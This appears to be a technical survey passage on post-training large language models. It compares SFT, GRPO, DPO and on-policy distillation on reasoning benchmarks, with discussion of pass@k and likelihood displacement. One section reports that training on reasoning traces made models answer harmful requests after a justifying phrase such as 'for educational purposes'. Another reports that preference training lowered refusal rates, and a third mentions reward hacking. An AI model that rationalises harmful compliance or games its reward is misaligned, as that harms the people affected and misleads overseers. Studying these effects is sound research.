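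Training on Countdown traces raised the AIME score far more than training on tidy human solutions to real mathematics problems, even though Countdown contains no geometry, algebra or science. The model must have carried over the procedure of trying something, checking it and going back. Training on the human solutions made the model worse on everything in the table, so a researcher who had tested SFT only on those would have concluded that it does not generalize.

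The base model must already have the knowledge that the procedure uses. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than the Qwen model but is weaker at reasoning, and Countdown traces raised its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Within the Qwen3 family, size also mattered. With the full mathematics traces, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 36 points on AIME but only two on LiveCodeBench. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or nothing on any test and kept writing very long responses, as the larger model did early in training.

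Ren and colleagues then ran GRPO with the same base model, questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on general tasks were mixed. Ren and colleagues do not claim that SFT is the better method, because the two runs used different amounts of compute and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. SFT also had the benefit of traces from a stronger model.

The experiments show that SFT on good long traces can generalize from one subject to another. They do not test a change of rules within a task, so they do not contradict the card-game result for SFT on bare answers.

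### Loss of safety

The same training made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave three models the 300 requests in HEx-PHI, a safety test, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Training on full mathematics traces substantially raised the share of requests that got a fully harmful answer. Training on the write-ups alone raised it much less. Both used the same harmless mathematics questions and answers, so the exploratory part of the traces seems to be responsible.

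Before training, the models often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards, they typically began with a warning, added a justification such as "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. Ren and colleagues used a list of phrases to detect such self-justification and found it in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% after training on write-ups and 67.3% after training on full traces. Longer responses have more chances to contain the phrases, so length alone may explain part of the difference.

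Their explanation is that the model learns to persist when it meets an obstacle, and in a harmful request the obstacle is its own refusal. The loss of safety would then be another case of generalization. All three were base models without safety training, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a finished product. The comparison is also between two kinds of SFT, so it doesn't show whether reward-based training on the same questions would do less harm.

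### Varied prompts, images and small data sets

If the model ignores a rule because it never changes during training, the obvious remedy is to vary it. Yu and colleagues' survey of reasoning SFT describes work by Lin and colleagues that systematically varies the prompts so that the model does not rely on their surface wording. The survey also cites several studies in which models trained without traces generalized poorly. The SFT runs in the card game had neither varied rules nor traces. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that take images as input. It also looks to the training data for the cause of the generalization gap, and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples.

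*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO on mathematics problems with images, using four Qwen models. Questions for both methods came from the same source, and larger Qwen models wrote the SFT traces. SFT on 2,000 examples reached about the same accuracy as GRPO on 20,000. With all the data, SFT was about two points ahead of GRPO for the three weaker models and slightly behind for the strongest, at 53.6% against 54.2%. DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, reached 56.0% on the strongest model.

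The likely reason is that a weak model often fails every attempt at a question, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Counting examples overstates SFT's data advantage, though, because each SFT example includes a full trace that a stronger model had to write, while a GRPO example is just a question and an answer. More data also helped GRPO, whereas SFT levelled off or declined slightly between 10,000 and 20,000 examples.

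On tests of general visual skills, the methods usually scored within two points of each other. On text-only tests, SFT transferred slightly better than GRPO. SFT damaged other skills more when the traces came from an unrelated source than from the model's own family, which could help explain why studies of transfer disagree.

Reward-based training also had trouble generalizing. In runs on 5,000 and 10,000 questions, the reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems rose and then fell. The researchers call this reward hacking, though ordinary overfitting to a small set of questions would look the same. Running SFT first reduced the problem.

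### New solutions or better odds

A model may become more accurate only because it finds the same solutions more often, so higher accuracy does not show that it has gained an ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RLVR adds ability by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. They compared models' scores on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after RLVR.

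The reward-trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the starting models overtook them as k, the number of samples, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its reward-trained version. In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

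An invented example with two questions shows how both can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first question 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.45, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.61 because the trained model usually fails the second question even in 256 tries.

GRPO can easily produce this pattern. These experiments sample eight attempts per question, and all eight attempts at the second question fail 85% of the time. The model then learns nothing from that question, while updates from easier questions change the weights that solving it depends on.

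Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model solved, at least once, nearly every problem that the reward-trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the reward-trained model's traces, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. Six reward-based algorithms gave similar results. Sampling the trained model more randomly helped a little but did not close the gap with the base model.

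By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces stayed well above its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that SFT on a stronger model's traces gives the student solutions it did not have.

### Counting different solutions

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, object that pass@k measures only answers, so they also examined the traces. They drew 256 responses per problem, grouped those with similar wording, and counted the groups separately for correct and incorrect responses. The table gives the average number of groups for models with 1.5 billion parameters. The SFT model was trained on R1's traces.

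| Training | AIME 2024, correct / incorrect | AIME 2025, correct / incorrect | AMC 2023, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| Reward | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| SFT | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
| SFT, then reward | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 |

Reward-based training removed about half of the distinct wrong responses, along with some of the distinct correct ones. SFT added many correct responses but left most of the wrong ones. SFT followed by reward-based training produced a model with several distinct correct responses and few wrong ones. Matsutani and colleagues offer this as the reason that this order works so well in practice.

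The counts exaggerate how many new methods SFT adds. A model that is right in 5% of its responses has only about 13 correct ones to group, so it can have at most about 13 groups, and any training that raises accuracy raises that limit. The grouping also compares characters rather than mathematics, so two differently worded versions of the same argument can count as two solutions, especially when traces are long.

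Both comparisons also match a model that learned from its own attempts against one that learned from a far stronger teacher. SFT can narrow a model's range too, as Cobbe and colleagues saw when they trained repeatedly on the same human solutions. These results therefore don't show that SFT adds ability and rewards cannot.

### Objections to reading pass@k as ability

One concern is that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, but lucky guesses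 can't explain the whole result, because the same crossover appeared in programming, where passing every test by luck is close to impossible.

The choice of k is harder to defend. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough samples, even random text would eventually include a correct solution. Pass@k therefore measures ability only for a given number of samples. They reply that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 samples, which is feasible. But raising a solution's probability from one in 1,000 to 50% changes what the model can do in practice, even if the base model could already produce that solution.

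Comparing models at the same k also doesn't account for the length of their responses. In the experiments by Ren's team, AIME responses grew from about 3,900 tokens before SFT to 16,600 after. At those lengths, 64 samples from the trained model contain about as many tokens as 272 from the base model. Part of a distilled model's advantage at equal k could therefore come from generating more tokens per sample.

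The reward-trained models were open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and most had trained on fairly small sets of questions. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), however, argues that reward-based training can do this if the questions follow a planned order, called a curriculum.

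The evidence suggests that typical RLVR runs of 2025 mostly made models more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find. Much SFT does the same. Training on 20,000 Countdown traces can't teach a model graduate-level science, so the gains on GPQA must have come from knowledge the model already had. Distillation on hundreds of thousands of traces from a stronger model is the best candidate for adding new ability.

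### Experiments that would settle the disputes

To test generalization, researchers could repeat the card game under fairer conditions, training copies of several weak and strong base models by reward and by SFT on full traces. In half of the runs for each method, the card values would vary from question to question, and one set of values would never appear in training. Each run would continue until its score on separate validation problems had stopped rising for long enough to rule out a temporary dip. The researchers would count all the compute used, including the teacher's, and record unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. If SFT on traces with varied card values still lowered the score on the unseen values while reward-based training raised it, SFT itself would be the cause. If both methods raised it, the earlier failures came from the data and the schedule.

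Testing whether training adds ability requires problems that the base model almost certainly can't solve. Researchers could write new programming problems with hidden tests, or theorems for a proof checker, and keep those that the base model fails in all of 10,000 attempts. Its chance of solving any one of them is then very likely below 0.03%. They would train copies of the model on other problems, using either a long run of reinforcement learning, SFT on the model's own successful traces, or SFT on a stronger model's traces. Then they would compare each copy with the base model on the reserved problems, at an equal number of generated tokens. If a copy solved these problems in 10% of its attempts, its success rate would have risen more than 300-fold, and it would be fair to call that new ability. If a method helped only on problems that the base model sometimes solves, it would only have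 made existing solutions more likely.

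## When does contrastive training harm the good trace?

Contrastive training can make the preferred trace less likely, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two traces' log-probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1, and a good trace starts with a log-probability of −20 and a bad one with −22. After training, the good trace is at −25 and the bad one at −45, so the gap has grown by 18, from 2 to 20. Multiplying 18 by β gives 1.8, and the loss is −log σ(1.8) = 0.15, down from 0.69. The loss has fallen even though the good trace is now e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times less likely.

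The loss can keep falling in this way for a long time. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that pushing the bad trace's probability towards zero satisfies the objective, whatever happens to the good trace's probability.

How much a fall of 5 in log-probability matters depends on the length of the trace. Spread evenly over 20 tokens, it cuts each token's probability by 22%. Over 5,000 tokens, the cut is 0.1% per token, which would hardly change what the model writes unless most of the fall were concentrated in a few important tokens.

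### Where the probability goes

Several groups had noticed the fall by 2024. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it likelihood displacement and worked out what causes it. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other texts gain whatever the two responses lose. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the gains go to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they go to much worse ones.

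Their simplest experiments used a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the gains went to variants such as "yes".

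This happens because a model scores each word in its vocabulary by comparing its internal state with that word's vector. Training moves the state towards the vector for "No" and away from the one for "Never". These vectors have a lot in common, including their negative meaning. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Let S<sub>+</sub> be the sum of the model's internal state vectors over all the tokens of the preferred response, and S<sub>−</sub> the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

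CHES = S<sub>+</sub> · S<sub>−</sub> − ‖S<sub>+</sub>‖²

The score is −‖S<sub>+</sub>‖² if the sums are at right angles and zero if they are equal. If S<sub>−</sub> points the same way but is twice as long, the score is +‖S<sub>+</sub>‖². Higher scores should mean more displacement. When models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, the preferred responses lost more probability the higher the score, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. A good and a bad trace can therefore differ in wording and still score high enough for the good one to lose probability.

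Razin and colleagues also found that safety training meant to make models prefer refusals can make them refuse less often. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each wrote two responses to every unsafe request in a test set, and the researchers trained the models on these pairs. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the training favored one refusal over the other. Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

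### Why reasoning pairs are exposed

Right and wrong traces for the same question share much of their text. There are also far more ways to get a mathematics problem wrong than right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as a reason why displacement harms reasoning, where several earlier studies had found that DPO lowers accuracy. Some of the probability that the correct trace loses may go to rewordings of it, but most of the rest will go to wrong solutions.

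*Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (2025) takes the more optimistic view that the update raises probabilities precisely where the traces differ. This holds exactly only for the shared opening. The sound Trace A and the wrong Trace C both end with "The answer is £", and training makes those words more likely after A's steps but less likely after C's. The model's internal states at those two points are probably similar, so the two changes interfere, and the words may become less likely even after A's steps.

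Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw displacement on long traces in *ChainPrune*. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write 16 traces for each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. In one experiment, they trained the model to prefer the shortest correct trace to much longer correct ones and to longer wrong ones. They report that in this kind of training, plain DPO made both the preferred and the rejected trace less likely.

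| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens per correct MATH-500 response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 92.4 | 3,709 |
| DPO | 51.3 | 90.4 | 2,777 |
| DPO with SFT term | 55.8 | 92.8 | 2,373 |

The drop on AIME 2024 is only about one problem, but Pan and colleagues averaged 16 runs, and scores fell on both tests.

DPO on long traces can also improve a model. *Olmo 3* paired traces from Qwen3-32B with traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. After this stage, its 32-billion-parameter model improved from 73.5% to 76.0% on AIME 2024 and from 75.8% to 81.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, while its two scores for following instructions fell by about three points. More SFT on the preferred traces alone made the model worse, so the rejected traces must have contributed to the improvement. Traces from such unequal models are also less alike than two attempts by the same model,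 which should reduce displacement.

### The repairs and what they cost

**Adding an SFT term** is the most common repair, and Pan and colleagues used it. Suppose the good trace in the worked example has 20 tokens. With the term that Pang and colleagues used, which divides by length, displacement raises the SFT part of the loss from 1.00 to 1.25 and lowers the DPO part from 0.69 to 0.15. The total still falls, from 1.69 to 1.40. The term therefore penalizes displacement but doesn't rule it out, and the penalty for a given drop in a trace's log-probability shrinks as traces get longer. It was still enough in Pang's experiment. Doing SFT before plain DPO was no substitute, because the preferred solutions lost even more probability when the model had already trained on them. As with SFT in general, the drawback of the added term is that the model also learns to copy lucky traces such as Trace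 B.

DPOP, a variant that Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only if the good trace has become less likely than under the reference model. It multiplies the fall in log-probability by a constant and subtracts the result from the gap. In the worked example, the fall is 5, so a constant of 5 changes the gap from 18 to 18 − 5 × 5 = −7, and the loss rises to 1.10 instead of falling to 0.15. Developers have another constant to tune, and preventing displacement doesn't guarantee better results. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tested a modified loss that limited the fall. Compared with DPO, it was slightly better at programming, worse on science and mathematics, and otherwise about the same.

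*ACPO* (2026) describes a similar constraint for models that take images as input. DPO and ACPO ended with nearly the same gap, about 27, between the rewards that the DPO loss implies for the preferred and rejected responses, but ACPO gave the preferred responses a much higher reward. The gap alone doesn't show this difference. Under DPO, the preferred reward rose and then fell back to about +2. A positive reward means that the response was still more likely than under the reference model, so DPO had lost only some of its earlier progress.

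**Filtering out similar pairs.** On the refusal task, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. Discarding 85% of the pairs wastes a lot of data, and in reasoning the most similar pairs may be the ones that isolate a single mistake. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* proposes keeping such pairs and learning from them without gradients.

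**Step-level pairs.** With methods such as Step-DPO, training no longer directly raises or lowers the probability of the shared steps. However, these methods require finding the first wrong step, and the two steps being compared may still be very similar. For example, "12 ÷ 3 = 4" and "12 × 4 = 48" share most of their symbols.

**Fresh samples.** Training on the model's own recent traces does not always prevent this harm, which occurred in the safety experiment even though the models had written the refusals themselves. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in GRPO, which always uses fresh samples. For each question, they sampled eight attempts, made one GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct attempts, and reset the model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter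 model on AIME problems, the correct attempts became less likely for a significant share of the questions. The smallest gains came on questions where a wrong attempt was nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format.

Removing the penalty on wrong attempts raised the probability of correct ones much more but lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points. Deng and colleagues reduced the penalty only on the tokens that most lowered the probability of correct attempts, which improved accuracy in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The damage can be worse when a model is trained to use a search tool. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes long, improbable wrong attempts that came to dominate the updates and contributed to a collapse in training.

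### Preference for length

DPO's reward for a trace is a sum over its tokens, so small per-token changes add up to a larger total in a longer trace. Dividing by length reduces this bias in the loss, but the training pairs can still have a length bias of their own. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) generated pairs from two models and always preferred the larger model's response. The preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, and in 87% of pairs from two Gemma models. A student trained on these pairs can lower its loss substantially by learning to write longer responses.

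Developers who want shorter traces reverse the preference, but this has its own side effects. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, plain DPO cut the model's correct AIME 2024 responses from 7,346 tokens to 6,144 but raised the number of steps from 253 to 306, because the model split its reasoning into smaller steps. Their method merges equivalent steps from different samples and trains the model to prefer traces that are short in both tokens and steps. With the SFT term, it reduced the responses to 5,688 tokens and 225 steps, and accuracy rose to 58.3%.

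Three language models also checked the MATH-500 traces for errors, and people reviewed the disputed cases. The number of faulty steps fell from 102 to 43, but the average trace also shrank from 146 steps to 72, so most of the improvement could be due to the shorter traces.

Pairs that train a model to be brief are more likely to cause displacement. A longer rejected trace tends to have a higher CHES score because it adds more vectors to S<sub>−</sub>, and nearly all of them point in roughly the same direction as the preferred trace's vectors. This may partly explain why both traces lost probability in Pan's experiment.

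Preference labels can also penalize checking. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human annotator to compare responses to 50 questions, and it consistently disfavoured responses that backtracked. Training on such labels would discourage models from finding and correcting mistakes, a habit that earlier experiments with long traces suggest is valuable.

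### Logic or authorship?

The two traces in a pair can also differ in ways unrelated to reasoning. This is a particular risk when different models write the good and bad traces.

Singh, Su and Howard (2026), in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, did this for questions that require combining two tables of data. GPT-4o wrote step-by-step solutions, and a judge kept those with the right answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote each good trace as a plausible but wrong version in the same format, changing numbers, names or logic, which produced 1,920 pairs. The researchers trained three models by SFT on the good traces, then with either DPO or contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which drops the reference model and adds an SFT term. The table gives average accuracy on four tests.

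| Starting model | SFT on good traces (%) | then DPO (%) | then CPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 30.5 | 16.8 | 41.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.8 | 26.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 21.8 | 33.0 |

The damage DPO did to two of the models is consistent with displacement, but accuracy alone can't confirm that displacement caused it. CPO's advantage over SFT is harder to interpret because CPO gave the models two more passes through the good traces than the SFT baseline had.

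The filter on good traces checked only the final answer, so it could let through lucky traces, which reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Singh and colleagues argue that lucky traces were rare, because a judge gave 92% of the good traces at least 4 out of 5 for correctness. But that score measures whether the final answer is right, so it can't distinguish lucky traces from sound ones. The judge's high scores for coherence and for agreement with the tables are better evidence that lucky traces were rare.

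Accuracy was higher when different models wrote the good and bad traces than when one model wrote both. Singh and colleagues think that traces from a single model are too similar in style for the student to tell good from bad. But if style helps the student tell them apart, the student may be learning to recognize which model wrote each trace. In their data, GPT-4o wrote every good trace and Gemini wrote every bad one, so authorship predicts the label perfectly.

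Curci and colleagues give a formula for this problem. If one model shows some habit in a fraction p<sub>c</sub> of its responses and the other in a fraction p<sub>r</sub>, a guess based on that habit alone picks the preferred response with probability

½ + ½ |p<sub>c</sub> − p<sub>r</sub>|

If GPT-4o used bold type in 90% of its traces and Gemini in 30%, guessing which model wrote a trace from bold type alone would be right 80% of the time. More data from the same two models wouldn't help, because the new pairs would have the same bias. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on formatting features such as bold type, leaving out content and length. On GSM8K questions, it scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

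Such pairs also made poor training data. OLMo2-1B gained 4.8 points on average when trained on judge-ranked responses from many models, but lost 0.1 points when the responses came from a fixed pair of models. To separate the effect of diversity from that of judging, Curci and colleagues then used responses from nine models without a judge. Three of the four students did better than with fixed pairs, but all four did much worse than with judged data. Curci and colleagues had turned off long reasoning in the models that generated the responses, so the effect could be different for long traces, where *Olmo 3* shows that a fixed pair can work.

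Singh's students did learn more than formatting. On questions with three tables, which they had not trained on, CPO raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 27.0% to 40.9%. They may have picked up GPT-4o's way of working through a table, which is partly style and partly logic. Another possible explanation is displacement. Traces by different authors are probably less similar than traces by the same author, so lowering the bad trace's probability harms the good one less, and the student learns more from the good trace whether or not it learns to recognize the error in the bad one.

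An experiment could separate these explanations by having each model write equal numbers of good and bad traces, then pairing each good trace with a bad one from the other model. The paired traces would still differ in style, but which model wrote a trace would no longer predict its label. If accuracy rose as much as before, recognizing the model that wrote each trace could not be the reason.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Nemotron-4B write both traces in every pair, so the preferred and rejected traces didn't differ in authorship. They trained Nemotron-8B on four kinds of pairs, one for each combination of right and wrong answers. Average accuracy in mathematics rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with all four kinds, including the one where the preferred trace was wrong and the rejected one right. Neither authorship nor a preference for correct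 answers can explain these gains.

Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning. In a further experiment, they had a language model score traces on five qualities and, for each quality, kept the pairs whose scores differed most. Selecting for step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before, worked most consistently, and 5,000 selected pairs did at least as well as the full 16,500. But in this experiment a 32-billion-parameter model wrote all the preferred traces and a 3-billion-parameter model wrote all the rejected ones, so the student could again have learned to tell the two models' writing apart.

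## Does the loss matter, or the source of the samples?

Most comparisons so far changed both the loss and the source of the traces. Some researchers argue that the source explains most of the difference in results and that the loss matters much less.

### Filtered SFT and a 0-or-1 reward

Filtered SFT, as in STaR, is closely related to training with a reward r of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If p is the model's chance of getting question x right, the gradient of the expected reward is

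E<sub>y∼π</sub>[r(y) ∇log π(y | x)] = p · E<sub>y∼π, correct</sub>[∇log π(y | x)]

SFT on the model's own correct traces moves the weights in the direction given by the average on the right. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) state this equivalence in *RL's Razor* for a method they call "1–0 Reinforce".

The factor p affects only how much each question counts. Under the plain reward, a question that the model solves 10% of the time counts one fifth as much as one it solves half the time. Keeping every correct trace gives the same weighting, because easy questions supply more of them. If developers instead keep the same number of correct traces per question, the two questions count equally. Under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the harder question counts one third as much as the easier one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives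 the objective that this division produces.

Penalizing failures by subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected gradient either. The probabilities of all the traces a model might write must add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over those traces is zero. Subtracting the constant can still make the gradient estimate less noisy.

The equality holds only while the model in training is still the one that wrote the traces. Suppose the model answers the pens question with the sound Trace A 30% of the time, the lucky Trace B 10% and the wrong Trace C 60%. The filter keeps A and B in a ratio of three to one. If a few updates raise A's probability to 45%, SFT still counts each old copy of A once, but an exact reward gradient computed from the old samples would have to count it 1.5 times, because the current model writes A more often.

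SFT on stored traces therefore has a fixed target of 75% A and 25% B, which training on fresh samples lacks. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per trace, the reward at first raises A's score three times as fast as B's, so A's lead keeps growing. If B had been more common than A, B's lead would have grown instead.

*On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) demonstrates the effect of stale samples in a very simple case. The researchers had Qwen3-32B answer a set of chat prompts, then trained the same model on all its answers. The expected gradient is zero at the start, yet the model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The researchers' explanation is that each batch is a random sample, so its gradient is not exactly zero. In their account, the model therefore drifts slightly, which makes the stored answers off-policy.

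*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar test with filtered traces. To make responses shorter, the filter kept only correct ones of up to 3,500 tokens. With new samples at every step, SFT quickly shortened the responses and preserved accuracy. When the loss and filter stayed the same but new samples came only every 50 steps, responses became only slightly shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

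### A DPO pair and a GRPO group of two

Contrastive and reward-based training are related in much the same way. Suppose GRPO samples just two traces, A and C. Their rewards are 1 and 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1, and the update follows

∇log π(A | x) − ∇log π(C | x)

The DPO gradient for the same pair has the same direction. Its size is βσ(−d), where d is the gap between the rewards that the DPO loss implies for the two traces. With β = 0.1, the size starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.014 when d reaches 1.8. GRPO's gradient for a mixed pair doesn't shrink this way, but mixed pairs become rarer as the model improves, since two samples form a mixed pair with probability 2p(1 − p).

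*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for larger groups, the GRPO gradient is a positively weighted average over all pairs of a right and a wrong trace. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards and ignores clipping. *It Takes Two* (2025) treats GRPO as an estimate of a contrastive gradient, in which group size mainly affects the noise. In its experiments, groups of two reached 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time.

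### DPO with fresh samples

If the gradients are so similar, DPO should come close to GRPO once it also trains on fresh samples. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems from NuminaMath and varied how often the model that wrote the samples received the latest weights. For DPO, they paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one. Offline DPO used only samples from the starting model.

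| Training | Steps between refreshes | MATH-500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the samples added about five points on MATH-500 and three on NuminaMath. Online DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO on these two tests and slightly behind on AMC 2023, but the differences are too small to rank the two methods, given standard errors of about 1.2 points on MATH-500, 0.5 on NuminaMath and 5 on AMC. Refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step and lets developers generate many responses in parallel.

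The offline samples also came from Llama, so the gap can't be due to a different model having written them. It was due to how recent the samples were. The pattern was the same for ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scored the responses. On AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness judged here by GPT-4, offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, online DPO 83.1% and GRPO 75.2%. However, the reward model tended to give higher scores to long responses, so some of these gains may be due to length.

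Changing the loss in other ways made little difference. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding an SFT term, using every right–wrong pair instead of one, and combining the DPO and GRPO losses, but none of these clearly helped. They say the SFT term didn't help because their runs had no serious likelihood displacement. Their experiment shows how much DPO gains from fresh samples, but they did not test how much GRPO would lose with older ones.

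### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines fresh samples from the student with a teacher's judgment of every token. Thinking Machines Lab describes it in four steps:

1. The student writes a trace.
2. The teacher reads the trace in a single forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token.
3. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
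4. A reward-based update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

Suppose the student writes Trace C and gives "×" a probability of 0.6 after "12", while the teacher gives it 0.05. The reward for that token is log(0.05/0.6), or −2.5. The final "48" gets a reward near zero because both models give it a probability close to 1 after "12 × 4 =". These per-token rewards locate the mistake more precisely than an outcome reward does. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student's answer counted ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if they wouldn't melt. The teacher gave low scores to the words that began the mistaken calculation, but not to the wrong final answer.

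The method can also penalize Trace B, even though nobody checks its steps. A teacher that would rarely add pens to pounds gives the "+" a low probability, whatever the final answer is. The penalty depends on what the teacher tends to write, and the teacher must also score text it might never have written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stresses that developers need to check how reliable the teacher's scores are on the student's traces.

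The Qwen team reported the best-known comparison with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from a model that had already trained on a teacher's traces.

| Measure | No further training | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU-hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute, but it had a stronger teacher that had already been trained. To remove the advantage of a larger teacher, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach the original base model. The student matched its teacher in about a seventh to a tenth as many steps as reinforcement learning had taken, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. Reinforcement learning still had to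 find the solutions first, so the experiment only measures how efficiently distillation can transfer an ability that another model has already learned.

They also compared on-policy distillation with SFT on more of a teacher's traces. After SFT on 400,000 prompts, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. They estimated that continued SFT would have needed about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach 70%. The estimate extends a trend line and assumes that SFT would not have levelled off.

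### The model as its own teacher

Developers without a stronger model can use the student model itself as the teacher by giving it extra information. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the student gets only the question and writes the response. The teacher gets the question plus useful context, and training reduces the KL divergence between their predictions at each token of the response. DAIL also gives its teacher extra information, but trains on rewritten expert solutions instead of the student's own text.

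*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to failed attempts. Its method, LEAF, first has the model try each training problem 20 times. For most attempts, the model also gets its previous response, whether it was right, and any error messages. The program clears this memory about every fifth attempt so that the model doesn't get stuck on one approach. For the update, the student answers the question without any memory, and the teacher is the same model given a memory that had led to a correct answer.

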